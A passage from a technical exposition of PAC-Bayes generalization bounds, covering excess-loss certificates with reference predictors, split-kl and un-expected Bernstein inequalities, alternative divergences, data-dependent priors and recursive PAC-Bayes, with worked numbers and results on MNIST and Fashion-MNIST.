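The gain is much smaller than the comparison of 0.013 with 0.033 suggested, mainly because of the split. Each half has its own KL of 300 but only 30,000 examples, so the complexity per example doubles. The complexity term contributes 0.0203 even if V_n is zero. Part of this comes from the list of candidates, which stops at 1/2. The theorem allows any list of values below 1 that the user fixes in advance. Adding 3/4 to the list lowers the certificate with separate bounds from 0.129 to 0.127.

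### Where the method fails

The certificate is invalid if the reference is trained on the same examples on which it is compared with the posterior. In the earlier example with 10^130 independent predictors of risk 0.132, the best one has a training error of about 0.10. If a user puts the whole posterior on this predictor and also takes it as the reference for both halves, V_n is zero and the formula gives 0.126, which is below the true risk. The formula is valid only when the reference's error is measured on examples that were not used to choose it, but here the learner chose the predictor for its low error on those examples.

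When training is unstable, the certificate is still valid but loose. With V_n = 0.18, the certificate is 0.173, much worse than the kl bound. Mhammedi and colleagues penalise large weights in their logistic regression partly to keep the classifiers from the two halves close to each other. They expect gradient descent to have a similar effect because it has a kind of built-in regularisation.

Noise in the posterior can also make V_n large, even when training is perfectly stable. For the 0-1 loss, V_n is at least the difference between the posterior's training error and the average test error of the references. If the noise in ρ raises the training error from 0.02 to 0.10 and the references have no noise, V_n is about 0.08 or more. The theorem also permits randomised references, whose average losses replace ℓ(h₁, Z) and ℓ(h₂, Z) in V_n. Randomising the references helps if noise causes the posterior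 and the references to make mistakes on the same examples.

Small samples are a problem for two reasons. A reference trained on half of a small dataset may differ a lot from the final predictor. On the two smallest datasets they tested, Mhammedi and colleagues found that V_n need not be small and that the kl bound was tighter. The doubled complexity also matters more when n is small relative to the KL. For example, with a training error of 0.10 and n = 60,000, the two-half bound is looser than the kl bound once the KL exceeds about 700, even if V_n is zero.

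### The remainder without a KL

The last bracket shrinks only like 1/√n if the reference predictors keep making mistakes. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called this term "disappointing" in a public report (NeurIPS, 2019). The loosened kl bound has no such term, and its gap shrinks like 1/n when the training error is close to zero. The reviewer therefore expected that the term could be removed, or that the worst-case estimate of its size was too pessimistic.

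The paper's answer is a lemma that ties the remainder to the risks of the references. With probability at least 1 − δ,

sqrt(V'_n/n) ≤ sqrt(2(L(h₁) + L(h₂))/n) + 4·sqrt(ln(4/δ))/n.

If some predictor makes no mistakes, a sensible learning algorithm can find references whose risk is of order 1/n, and the remainder then also shrinks like 1/n. In the running example, the remainder would fall from 0.0042 to 0.0002 if the references made no test errors.

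With noisy labels, the remainder is of order 1/√n, but so is the square-root term of the kl bound, which also contains the KL. The remainder also reflects a real uncertainty, the sampling noise in the error of a single predictor. With zero training error, V_n = 0 and the same prior for both halves, the two-half bound has a gap of 0.021, four times the kl bound's 0.005. The doubled complexity and the limit of 1/2 on η cause this difference, not the remainder.

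### The reference or the new inequality?

The paper combines the reference, informed priors and the new lemma. The meta-reviewer, whose report NeurIPS (2019) also published, objected that the paper did not show how much each idea contributed, and guessed that the reference mattered most. The meta-reviewer also criticised the name "un-expected Bernstein", because every empirical Bernstein inequality replaces an expected square with an observed one.

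The meta-review pointed out that subtracting a reference's loss, which it calls biasing, also works with Tolstikhin and Seldin's older variance bound. Mhammedi and colleagues do this in an appendix by applying the older bound to the excess losses on each half, bounding the references' risks separately and combining the results. The variance of the excess losses then replaces their mean square, which helps if the posterior is consistently better or worse than the references. They also derive a version with better constants.

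Biasing the older bound works in principle, but it needs a lot of data. With 60,000 examples, V_n = 0.01 and excess losses that average to zero, its gap is 0.073, against 0.029 for the un-expected Bernstein bound and 0.033 for the kl bound. The gap is larger, again, because the variance has to be estimated. With six million examples and the same KL, the biased version of the older bound has a gap of 0.0027, tighter than the kl bound's 0.0031. The meta-review's guess is therefore reasonable for large samples, but on smaller ones, whether the reference helps depends on which inequality is used.

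*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* retested the bounds with informed priors for all of them and found little difference between those with and without a reference predictor. It attributes this to the informed priors, which make the KL divergence small and so leave less room for the reference predictor to tighten the bound.

### References that learn as they go

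The general form of the theorem allows a different reference for each example, rather than one trained on each fixed half, as long as the example was not used to train its own reference. In the second half, for instance, the reference for example j can be trained on all j − 1 examples before it. These online references become increasingly similar to the final predictor, which should make V_n smaller. Mhammedi and colleagues expected a substantial improvement but did not test it, because retraining for every example takes too much computation.

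Biggs and Guedj did test it. They start at the first example and go through the whole sample in one direction, so there are no halves. The excess losses are no longer independent, but each reference is fixed by the time its example arrives, and this is enough for the exponential moments to multiply. The bound therefore uses all n examples with a single KL. Biggs and Guedj also prove that the kl inequality for one predictor holds for the average risk of the online references:

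average risk of the references ≤ kl⁻¹(their average loss | ln(1/δ)/n).

The single KL makes a large difference in the running example. The table gives the gap L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) for KL = 300 and δ = 0.05, with V_n = 0.01 and a reference error of 0.10 in each row that has a reference. Each reference is bounded separately.

| bound | n = 60,000 | n = 6,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl, no reference | 0.033 | 0.0031 |
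| Tolstikhin and Seldin, two halves | 0.073 | 0.0027 |
| Un-expected Bernstein, two halves | 0.029 | 0.0020 |
| Un-expected Bernstein, online references | 0.017 | 0.0014 |

The certificate with online references is 0.117 at 60,000 examples. An online V_n of 0.01 may be optimistic, since the earliest references have seen very little data. But the certificate stays tighter than the kl bound until V_n reaches about 0.063, three times the limit for two halves.

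Biggs and Guedj retrained the reference only after every 150 examples to keep the computation manageable, which meant about 170 training runs on their largest dataset. For the first 150 examples, before they had a reference, they set the reference loss to zero. They repeated the logistic-regression experiments of Mhammedi and colleagues without informed priors to isolate the effect of the reference. They also replaced the un-expected Bernstein inequality with one of their own, which treats positive and negative excess losses separately.

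On Adult, a census dataset with about 26,000 training examples, their bound was 0.211, the kl bound was 0.234 and the test error was 0.170. On Haberman, a medical dataset with about 245 training examples, their bound was 0.502 and the kl bound was 0.414. The online references generally tightened the bound on the larger datasets and loosened it on the smaller ones, where they approximated the final predictor poorly.

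Biggs and Guedj also report much worse results for the un-expected Bernstein bound with online references, for example 0.384 on Adult. However, the formula they print for this bound adds the upper limit on the references' risk without subtracting the references' average training loss. If the experiments used the printed formula, the reported values are too high by about that loss, and the corrected value for Adult would be roughly 0.21, about the same as for their own inequality. The experiment is therefore good evidence for online references, but it does not establish which inequality to use with them.

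Later work changes the reference in another way. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) uses a randomised reference, drawn from a distribution π learned on part of the data, and subtracts only a fraction γ of its loss:

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π)] + γL(π).

With γ = 1/2, an example that both predictors get wrong contributes 1/2 to the bracket instead of 0, so less of the shared noise cancels, but any looseness in the bound on the reference's risk is halved. The bound on L(π) can also use the full sample, including the part that trained π, because π is a posterior relative to an earlier prior. The two-half method can bound a reference's risk only with examples that the reference has not seen. Seldin handles the random reference by drawing a new predictor from π for each example and treating it as part of that example. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies the same decomposition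 to reinforcement learning.

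## Choosing the inequality for losses with three or more values

The excess loss takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and is 0 on nearly all examples if the learning algorithm is stable. The kl inequality suits losses with two values, and Bernstein-type inequalities suit losses with low variance, but an excess loss can be close to two-valued or have low variance. The split-kl inequality combines the advantages of both by representing a three-valued loss with two binary variables.

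### What kl and Bernstein each miss

For a two-valued loss, the kl inequality is close to the best possible, and Seldin notes that working directly with the binomial distribution gains very little. For any other loss, the inequality does not account for probability on values between the smallest and largest. Seldin's extreme example is a loss that always equals 1/2. Every sample average then equals the expected loss, but with n = 100 and δ = 0.05 the kl inequality still allows a gap of 0.12 between them.

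Bernstein-type inequalities take advantage of low variance but are loose for losses that are nearly two-valued. Empirical Bernstein is also looser because it has to estimate the variance. Un-expected Bernstein uses the mean square instead, which is high for a loss that is nearly always 1, even though its variance is almost zero. Tolstikhin and Seldin, and later Mhammedi and colleagues, left open how to combine the advantages of the kl and Bernstein inequalities.

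### The split-kl inequality

Wu and Seldin (2022) answered the question for three-valued losses in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*. Let Z lie between a and b, and fix a middle value μ in advance. Define

Z⁺ = max(0, Z − μ) and Z⁻ = max(0, μ − Z).

Then Z = μ + Z⁺ − Z⁻, and the same equation holds for the expectations. If Z takes only the values a, μ and b, then Z⁺/(b − μ) and Z⁻/(μ − a) each take only the values 0 and 1, so the kl inequality suits both.

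The mean of Z exceeds its sample average if the positive part is larger than it looks or the negative part is smaller. The bound therefore needs an upper limit on the first and a lower limit on the second. As before, kl⁻¹(q|c) is the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c. Write kl_low⁻¹(q|c) for the smallest such p, and A₊ and A₋ for the sample averages of the two rescaled parts. With δ/2 for each limit, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

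E[Z] ≤ μ + (b − μ)·kl⁻¹(A₊ | ln(2/δ)/n) − (μ − a)·kl_low⁻¹(A₋ | ln(2/δ)/n).

When the loss always equals 1/2, setting μ = 1/2 makes both parts zero, and the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.018.

The PAC-Bayes form applies the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to each part in the same way. For the excess loss, a = −1, μ = 0 and b = 1. Let P₊ be the share of examples on which only the posterior's predictor errs, averaged over ρ, and P₋ the share on which only the reference h* errs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

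L(ρ) − L(h*) ≤ kl⁻¹(P₊|c) − kl_low⁻¹(P₋|c), where c = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ))/n.

The user has no parameter to choose. Bisection finds the lower inverse as it does the upper one, but on the interval from 0 to q. As *Recursive PAC-Bayes* points out, Biggs and Guedj used a slight variation of this inequality for their online references.

### An excess-loss example

For example, we can compare the posterior with a reference fixed in advance on all n = 60,000 examples, with KL = 300 and δ = 0.05. If the excess loss is 1 on 1% of the examples, −1 on another 1% and 0 on the rest, its average is 0 and its mean square is 0.02.

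To use the kl bound, we map Z to (Z + 1)/2, which has a mean of 1/2. The bound then allows a gap of 0.0506, and undoing the rescaling doubles it to 0.101. For the un-expected Bernstein bound, the best η in the usual list is 1/2, which gives

0.386 · 0.02 + 304.9/30,000 = 0.0077 + 0.0102 = 0.0179.

For split-kl, c is 0.00516. The upper limit on the positive part is 0.0237 and the lower limit on the negative part is 0.0030, so the bound is 0.0207.

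The next table keeps the total share of disagreements at 2% but changes their direction. Each entry is the gap between the expected excess loss and its average on the sample.

| only the posterior errs | only the reference errs | kl after rescaling | un-expected Bernstein | split-kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.101 | 0.0179 | 0.0207 |
| 2% | 0% | 0.101 | 0.0179 | 0.0177 |
| 0% | 2% | 0.101 | 0.0179 | 0.0163 |

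The gap in the un-expected Bernstein bound depends only on how often the posterior and the reference disagree. The gap in the split-kl bound also depends on which of them is right, and it is smallest when the posterior corrects the reference's mistakes and makes no new ones.

When disagreements go both ways equally, split-kl is looser than the un-expected Bernstein bound because it allows for the worst fluctuation in both parts at once, although the two rarely occur together. For large n, the split-kl gap approaches 2·sqrt(2 · 0.01 · c), which is √2 times the sqrt(2 · 0.02 · c) approached by un-expected Bernstein with the best η. Wu and Seldin's description of split-kl as almost tight for three-valued variables is true of each part separately, but the combined square-root term can be up to √2 times as large as the variance requires.

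Split-kl also works with the two-half construction. The complexity is then the average of KL(ρ‖π₁) and KL(ρ‖π₂), divided by n/2. The theorem as printed instead uses the KL of ρ from an even mixture of the two priors, which can be smaller than the average that the proof needs. In the earlier two-half example with V_n = 0.01, split-kl gives a certificate of 0.128 if the disagreements are equally common in both directions. The un-expected Bernstein bound gave 0.129, or 0.127 with 3/4 added to the list of η, so the choice of inequality hardly matters there.

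### Simulated comparisons

Wu and Seldin compared four inequalities on the average of 100 independent draws from {−1, 0, 1}, with δ = 0.05. The comparison involves no posterior, so it tests only the inequalities themselves. In the symmetric case, −1 and 1 were equally likely, and the probability of 0 varied from 0 to 1. The kl inequality was tightest when 0 never occurred, followed by split-kl and then un-expected Bernstein. As 0 became more common, kl became looser than split-kl and un-expected Bernstein, which stayed close to each other. Empirical Bernstein was the loosest over most of the range and was tighter than kl only when almost every draw was 0.

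In the skewed case, 99% of the non-zero draws were 1. The kl inequality did well when 0 was rare, and un-expected Bernstein did well when 0 was common. Split-kl matched the better of the two at both extremes and beat all the other inequalities when about 60% of the draws were 0.

Applying the formulas to three possible samples of 100 draws shows the size of these differences:

| sample | kl | empirical Bernstein | un-expected Bernstein | split-kl |
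|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 1, 50 at −1 | 0.241 | 0.447 | 0.298 | 0.267 |
| 5 at 1, 5 at −1, 90 at 0 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| 40 at 1, 60 at 0 | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.136 |

Split-kl is close to the best in every sample, and in the third its gap is a third smaller than that of any other inequality. That sample contains no −1, so split-kl reduces to the kl inequality for a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time. The ordinary kl inequality treats the same data as a coin with values −1 and 1, which has a much larger variance.

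With 1,000 draws, empirical Bernstein became tighter than un-expected Bernstein in the skewed case when less than 60% of the draws were 0, because the term it adds for estimating the variance shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Split-kl was still the tightest. In the symmetric case with many zeros, the three inequalities other than kl performed about equally well.

Wu and Seldin also tested continuous losses between 0 and 1 with a mean of 1/2. The kl inequality gave the tightest bound when the variance was large, and empirical Bernstein did when the variance was small and the sample large enough. Un-expected Bernstein did poorly because the mean square of such a loss is at least 1/4, however small its variance.

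### More than three values

The original split is loose for losses with more than three values, because at least one of the two parts is no longer a coin flip. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* needed a bound for four values, since subtracting γ times the reference's loss gives an excess loss of −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. Its solution applies to any finite set of values b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K. Let α_j = b_j − b_(j−1) be the length of step j. Then

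Z = b₀ + Σ_j α_j · 1(Z ≥ b_j),

where 1(Z ≥ b_j) is 1 if Z is at least b_j and 0 otherwise. Seldin compares this to a progress bar whose segments light up one after another until they reach the value of Z. Each segment is a coin flip, so we can bound its probability by kl and add up the results. If F_j is the share of examples with a loss of at least b_j, averaged over ρ, the PAC-Bayes form is

E_ρ[E[Z]] ≤ b₀ + Σ_j α_j · kl⁻¹(F_j | (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2K√n/δ))/n).

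For the values −1, 0 and 1, this is the same as the earlier bound, because an upper limit on the share of examples with a loss of at least 0 also gives a lower limit on the share with a loss of −1.

The real-valued loss in the earlier example was 0.45 on half the examples and 0.55 on the other half. If the user knows in advance that these are the only two possible values, the loss can be rescaled to 0 and 1 before applying the kl bound. Converting back to the original scale gives a gap of about 0.005, a tenth of the 0.051 that the kl bound gives without rescaling. Solving the coin-betting inequality numerically gave the same figure but took far more computation.

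The gain is smaller when the losses are spread out. Suppose the loss takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally often, with n = 60,000 and KL = 300. The kl bound again has a gap of 0.051, and the split version has a gap of 0.045. If the bound could use the true variance, the square-root term would be 0.036. Applying kl to four segments adds only ln 4 ≈ 1.4 to the complexity. Most of the remaining looseness comes from adding up the worst case for every segment.

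For continuous losses, Seldin divides the range into segments and measures how much of each segment lies below the loss. This works well if most losses lie near the segment boundaries, which the user must choose in advance. Adding boundaries reduces the information lost within each segment but increases the ln K term.

### Changing the KL instead

All the inequalities so far leave KL(ρ‖π) in place and change what multiplies it. Another line of work replaces the KL with a different measure of the distance between posterior and prior. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* uses the ZCP divergence, named after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. With r(h) = ρ(h)/π(h) and m = √(2n)/δ, it is

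D = the average, over h drawn from π, of |r(h) − 1| · sqrt(ln(1 + m²(r(h) − 1)²)).

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all posteriors and all sample sizes at once,

L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) ≤ (√2·D + 2 + sqrt(ln(2√n/δ)))/√n.

The proof splits the gap under ρ into the gap under π and a correction weighted by r(h) − 1. The gap under π needs no complexity term because π is fixed in advance. The correction is zero wherever ρ and π agree, so only the probability mass that ρ shifts relative to π contributes. Up to logarithmic factors, D is at most of order sqrt(KL · TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to any set of predictors, and is at most 1.

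The KL can be large while the TV is small. In the paper's simplest example, which has two outcomes, the posterior gives probability 0.1 to an outcome that had prior probability 0.1 · e^(−100). The KL is about 9.9, but the TV is 0.1 and their product is only about 1.

Trained models are usually in the opposite situation. A Gaussian posterior with the same covariance as its prior and KL = 300 has a TV of almost exactly 1. How the ZCP bound compares with the others then depends on its constants, which are poor. Suppose π is uniform over e^300 predictors and ρ puts all its mass on one of them. With n = 60,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the gap is 0.190 for the ZCP bound, 0.051 for Pinsker's form, and 0.033 for the exact kl bound at a training error of 0.10.

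Now suppose that ρ keeps 99% of the prior's mass and moves the remaining 1% to one predictor with prior weight e^(−30,000). The KL is again 300, but the ZCP gap falls to 0.035. This is smaller than the gap from Pinsker's form and roughly equal to the gap from the kl bound. A posterior that stays so close to its prior is useful only if the prior already predicts well.

This first bound contains neither the training error nor the variance. The paper also proves an empirical Bernstein version and a kl version, in which the sample variance and L_n(ρ) appear where they did before. Only the complexity changes, roughly from KL to KL · sqrt(TV) with extra logarithmic factors, so these results do not reduce the training error under the root. The explicit versions also contain a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of r(h) and can be infinite when the KL is finite.

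Other work derives bounds for many divergences from the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* uses this inequality to remove the ln(2√n) term for a single predictor from a finite class. However, the resulting bound contains ln(1/π_min), where π_min is the smallest prior weight on any predictor. With a uniform prior, the bound at best equals the older weighted bound for countable classes, which never had the ln(2√n) term. With any other prior, it can be much worse. Its left-hand side is still kl(L_n(h)‖L(h)).

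Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, obtain a PAC-Bayes bound with the power divergence, which averages r(h)^β for some β > 1. The gap still shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the training error. For a posterior on one of e^300 equally weighted predictors, their formula gives 0.448 at β = 2 and 0.067 at the best β, about 1.03, both above Pinsker's 0.051. The bound also replaces the user's choice of prior with the average of the posterior over all possible samples, which depends on the unknown data distribution. Liu and colleagues say that numerical study is still needed to assess how tight their bounds are for practical algorithms.

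Some reasons to change the divergence have little to do with the rate. The KL divergence is infinite if the posterior puts mass where the prior has none. *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) avoids this restriction by using total variation and Wasserstein distances. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, so it also accounts for how close two predictors are. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead measures the divergence after mapping the network's weights to another space. By the data-processing inequality, this mapping cannot increase the divergence, but the result is generally harder to compute.

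### A rule for choosing

The type of loss settles most cases:

| loss | inequality to try first |
|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | PAC-Bayes-kl |
| excess 0-1 loss, disagreements nearly all in one direction | split-kl |
| excess 0-1 loss, disagreements about equal in both directions | un-expected Bernstein |
| a few values known in advance | split-kl with one segment per step |
| continuous loss with low variance, large sample | empirical Bernstein or coin-betting |

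A user who does not know which way the disagreements will go can compute both the split-kl and un-expected Bernstein bounds, each at δ/2, and report the smaller. Halving δ adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to the complexity term. For a certificate computed from a trained model, KL remains the sensible default divergence unless the posterior has moved only a small part of the prior's mass or has left the prior's support.

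## Learning the prior from data without wasting the data

The square-root term in the standard bounds contains the product of the training error and the KL, so dividing the KL by four shrinks the term as much as dividing the training error by four. A small KL requires a prior close to the final posterior, and the obvious way to find one is to learn it from data. But the ordinary bound can't be evaluated on the examples used to train its prior. The methods below limit this loss of data in different ways.

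### Informed priors

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, learned a prior from one part of the training set, S₁, and used it to certify support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a linear boundary. Given S₁, the prior π₁ is fixed and independent of the remaining examples S₂, so the PAC-Bayes-kl bound applies to S₂. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* gives the resulting bound. If S₂ has n₂ ≥ 8 examples and L₂(ρ) is the training error on them alone, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

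kl(L₂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂.

The posterior ρ may still depend on all the data, but the bound's denominator is smaller because it counts only the examples in S₂. In the running example, with 30,000 of the 60,000 examples in S₂, an informed prior helps only if it reduces the KL from 300 to below about 146. Reducing the KL to 30 lowers the certificate from 0.133 to 0.116. A KL of 30 with all 60,000 examples in the denominator would give 0.111.

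Ambroladze and colleagues found their bound tighter than the original. Using it to choose the classifier's settings also compared favourably with cross-validation and took much less computation. However, *Recursive PAC-Bayes* notes that in their experiments the benefit of learning the prior did not always outweigh the loss of S₁.

The split need not be even. Suppose the learned weights behave like a sample average. The weights learned from m examples then differ from those learned from all n by an average squared distance of D(1/m − 1/n), where D measures how much the contribution of a single example varies. With Gaussian noise σ, the KL divided by the n − m remaining examples is, on average,

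D/(2σ²mn).

This keeps falling as m grows, but the logarithmic term is divided by fewer examples. If D is such that an even split gives a KL of 30, using about two thirds of the data for the prior gives the best certificate, 0.115. Using a quarter gives 0.121.

### Using each half for both purposes

Instead of discarding S₁ after training the prior, a user can learn π₁ from S₁ and π₂ from S₂, and evaluate each prior on the other half. The two resulting statements can be combined because kl is jointly convex. For any a between 0 and 1,

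kl(a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₂ ‖ a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂) ≤ a·kl(q₁‖p₁) + (1 − a)·kl(q₂‖p₂).

To see why, suppose we choose the first pair of coins with probability a and the second pair otherwise. The right-hand side is the divergence for an observer who knows which pair we chose, and the left-hand side is the divergence for one who doesn't. By the data-processing inequality, hiding this information cannot increase the divergence.

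Now let a = 1/2, let q₁ and q₂ be the posterior's training errors on the two halves, and set both p₁ and p₂ to L(ρ). The average of q₁ and q₂ is L_n(ρ). Applying the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to each half at δ/2 gives the forward-and-backward bound:

kl(L_n(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂) + 2·ln(4√(n/2)/δ)) / n.

Mhammedi and colleagues prove this result for their comparisons with the kl bound. Their lemma gives the logarithmic term as ln(2n/δ) for equal halves, but the terms in their proof add up to ln(8n/δ²), as in the formula here. In the running example, this correction adds only 4.4 to a numerator of about 75.

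The denominator is n again, but the numerator now contains two divergences and two logarithms. With both divergences equal to 30, the certificate is 0.116, the same as with one informed prior and half the data. The bound averages the complexities of the two halves, so it cannot be much tighter than the better half alone. Its advantages are that it uses the whole sample to measure training error and doesn't require the user to choose which half trains the prior.

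### A prior at the expected output

A prior must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the unknown distribution of the data. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012) considered priors learned from a separate set of data and an "expectation prior", which depends on the distribution and needs no separate data. In *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018) developed the idea of an expectation prior for stable learning algorithms.

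Let w be the weights that the algorithm learns from the sample, and E[w] their average over all possible samples of size n. Rivasplata and colleagues centre a Gaussian posterior on w and a Gaussian prior with the same noise σ on E[w], so that

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − E[w]‖²/(2σ²).

Nobody can compute E[w], but the bound needs only an upper limit on this distance. The limit comes from the algorithm's sensitivity β_n, which is the farthest the learned weights can move, over all possible samples, when one example changes.

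The derivation has two steps. If we reveal the examples one at a time, our best prediction of w moves by at most β_n each time. These moves are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up, and the average distance between w and E[w] is at most β_n√n. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to functions that change little when one example changes, then limits how far the distance can exceed its average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

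KL(ρ‖π) ≤ (nβ_n²/(2σ²)) · (1 + sqrt(½·ln(1/δ)))².

Substituting this into the kl bound gives a certificate that fails with probability at most 2δ and uses all n examples. If β_n is proportional to 1/n, the upper bound on the KL divergence itself shrinks like 1/n.

SVMs have this property when they are trained with a penalty on large weights. If λ is the strength of the penalty and the feature vectors have length at most 1, then β_n is at most 2/(λn). With n = 60,000, σ = 1 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the limit on the KL is 1.9 for λ = 0.01 and about a hundred times larger, at 185, for λ = 0.001.

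The limit can also be much larger than the KL. In the earlier example, where the weights behave like a sample average, the prior centred on E[w] has an average KL of 30, the same as an informed prior from an even split. Using that KL in the bound would give a certificate of 0.111, since all 60,000 examples enter the bound. But the user has to use the limit instead, which for such a learner is at least 11 times the average KL. The certificate is then at least about 0.135, slightly worse than the 0.133 from the original prior.

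Rivasplata and colleagues tested SVMs with a Gaussian kernel on five datasets and reported results for the smallest (768 examples) and the largest (7,200). Two earlier stability-based bounds were trivial at almost all settings. The new bound was informative when the penalty was strong but loose when it was weak. On the small dataset, it was tighter than a standard bound with a prior centred at zero for nearly all settings with a strong penalty. On the large dataset, it was tighter over a narrower range of settings. However, choosing the settings by minimising the new bound gave a test error of about 0.12 on the large dataset, much lower than the error from minimising the standard bound.

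The sensitivity β_n describes how stable the learned weights are across every possible dataset, so it has to be derived from theory. Rivasplata and colleagues did not derive it for neural networks trained by gradient descent, leaving that to future work. The V_n of Mhammedi and colleagues also describes stability, but it compares losses on the actual sample. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any prediction, so V_n can be zero when β_n is large. In the bound, a small β_n limits the KL but leaves the training error under the root. V_n replaces that training error and does not change the KL.

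*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) goes a step further and centres the prior on the output for the actual sample. The usual exchange of the averages over the prior and over samples is then impossible, so the paper keeps them in their original order. With π_S for a prior that depends on the sample S, its theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

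E_ρ[f(h, S)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π_S) + ln E_S[E_{π_S}[e^(f(h, S))]] + ln(1/δ).

A Gaussian posterior with the same centre and noise as the prior has a KL of zero. The penalty for reusing the data is then in the exponential moment, which is small only if the algorithm is stable.

Even the best prior that ignores the sample can be worse than a learned one. Suppose an algorithm uses its first 1,000 examples to pick one of e^300 equally likely predictors and ignores the rest. No prior chosen without the sample can have an average KL below 300. A prior learned from those 1,000 examples has a KL of zero, and 59,000 examples remain for the bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that, for bounds linear in the KL, such as Catoni's with a fixed C, a data-dependent prior can give an informative bound where the best data-independent prior gives a vacuous one.

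### Recursive PAC-Bayes

An informed-prior bound treats a prior trained on 100 examples the same as one trained on 30,000, and does not use the information the data already contain about the prior's own risk. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* aims to keep this information by repeatedly applying the earlier decomposition with the factor γ.

The user splits the sample into T chunks S₁, …, S_T and builds a sequence of distributions from a data-free prior π₀ to the final posterior π_T = ρ. For each stage t from 2 onwards,

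L(π_t) = [L(π_t) − γ_t·L(π_{t−1})] + γ_t·L(π_{t−1}).

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives an upper limit B₁ on L(π₁). At each later stage, the split-kl bound gives an upper limit E_t on the bracket, with π_{t−1} as the prior for π_t. The certificate then follows from

B_t = E_t + γ_t·B_{t−1}.

Each of the T bounds gets a share δ/T of the failure probability. The next table shows which data may enter each stage when T = 4, with the chunk sizes that the paper used for 60,000 examples:

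| stage | size of new chunk | data that may shape π_t | data that may shape γ_t | examples in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | S₁ | not needed | 60,000 |
| 2 | 7,500 | S₁ and S₂ | S₁ | 52,500 |
| 3 | 15,000 | S₁ to S₃ | S₁ and S₂ | 45,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | all | S₁ to S₃ | 30,000 |

The bound at stage t uses chunk S_t and every later chunk. It can use S_t, even though π_t was trained on it, because π_t is the posterior at that stage and only the prior π_{t−1} has to be independent of the data. It can use the later chunks because nothing at that stage depends on them. The last chunk therefore enters all four bounds, and even the first chunk enters one.

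The user trains π_t on S_t, but can already use the larger example count from the last column in the training objective. This weakens the pull towards the prior, so π_t can move further. Early chunks can be small because they are used only to move the distribution quickly into a good region. The early bounds are loose, but with γ = 1/2 and eight stages, B₁ contributes only 1/128 of its value to the final certificate.

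Adding another stage lowers the certificate only if E_t is less than (1 − γ_t)·B_{t−1}. The user may choose γ_t from a list by comparing the resulting certificates, provided a union bound covers the list.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* compared its method with three others on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), which each have 60,000 training examples and ten classes. The predictors were neural networks with Gaussian noise on the weights, and γ was 1/2 throughout. The method with an informed prior and excess loss follows Mhammedi and colleagues, except that it trains the prior and a noise-free reference network on one half of the data and computes the bound only on the other half. The "gap" columns give the bound minus the test error. All results are averages over five runs.

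| method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | gap | Fashion test error | Fashion bound | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.122 | 0.384 | 0.464 | 0.080 |
| informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.037 | 0.413 | 0.440 | 0.027 |
| informed prior and excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.041 | 0.285 | 0.342 | 0.057 |
| recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.182 | 0.266 | 0.404 | 0.138 |
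| recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.094 | 0.213 | 0.293 | 0.080 |
| recursive, 6 stages | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.061 | 0.192 | 0.242 | 0.050 |

The informed prior tightened the bound but slightly increased the test error. Adding the excess loss then reduced the MNIST bound from 0.408 to 0.192. This improvement came entirely from a better posterior, since the gap grew slightly, from 0.037 to 0.041. The same is true of the eight-stage recursion on MNIST, which has the lowest bound but a larger gap than either method with a single informed prior. On Fashion-MNIST, the recursion has a slightly smaller gap than the excess-loss method (0.050 against 0.057), but most of the improvement in the bound still came from the posterior.

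A bound can affect the posterior in this way because each method trains its posterior by minimising a version of its own bound. With the plain informed prior on MNIST, the posterior stayed close to a prior that made many mistakes, with a KL of only about 24. The certificate was therefore close to the test error, but the test error was high.

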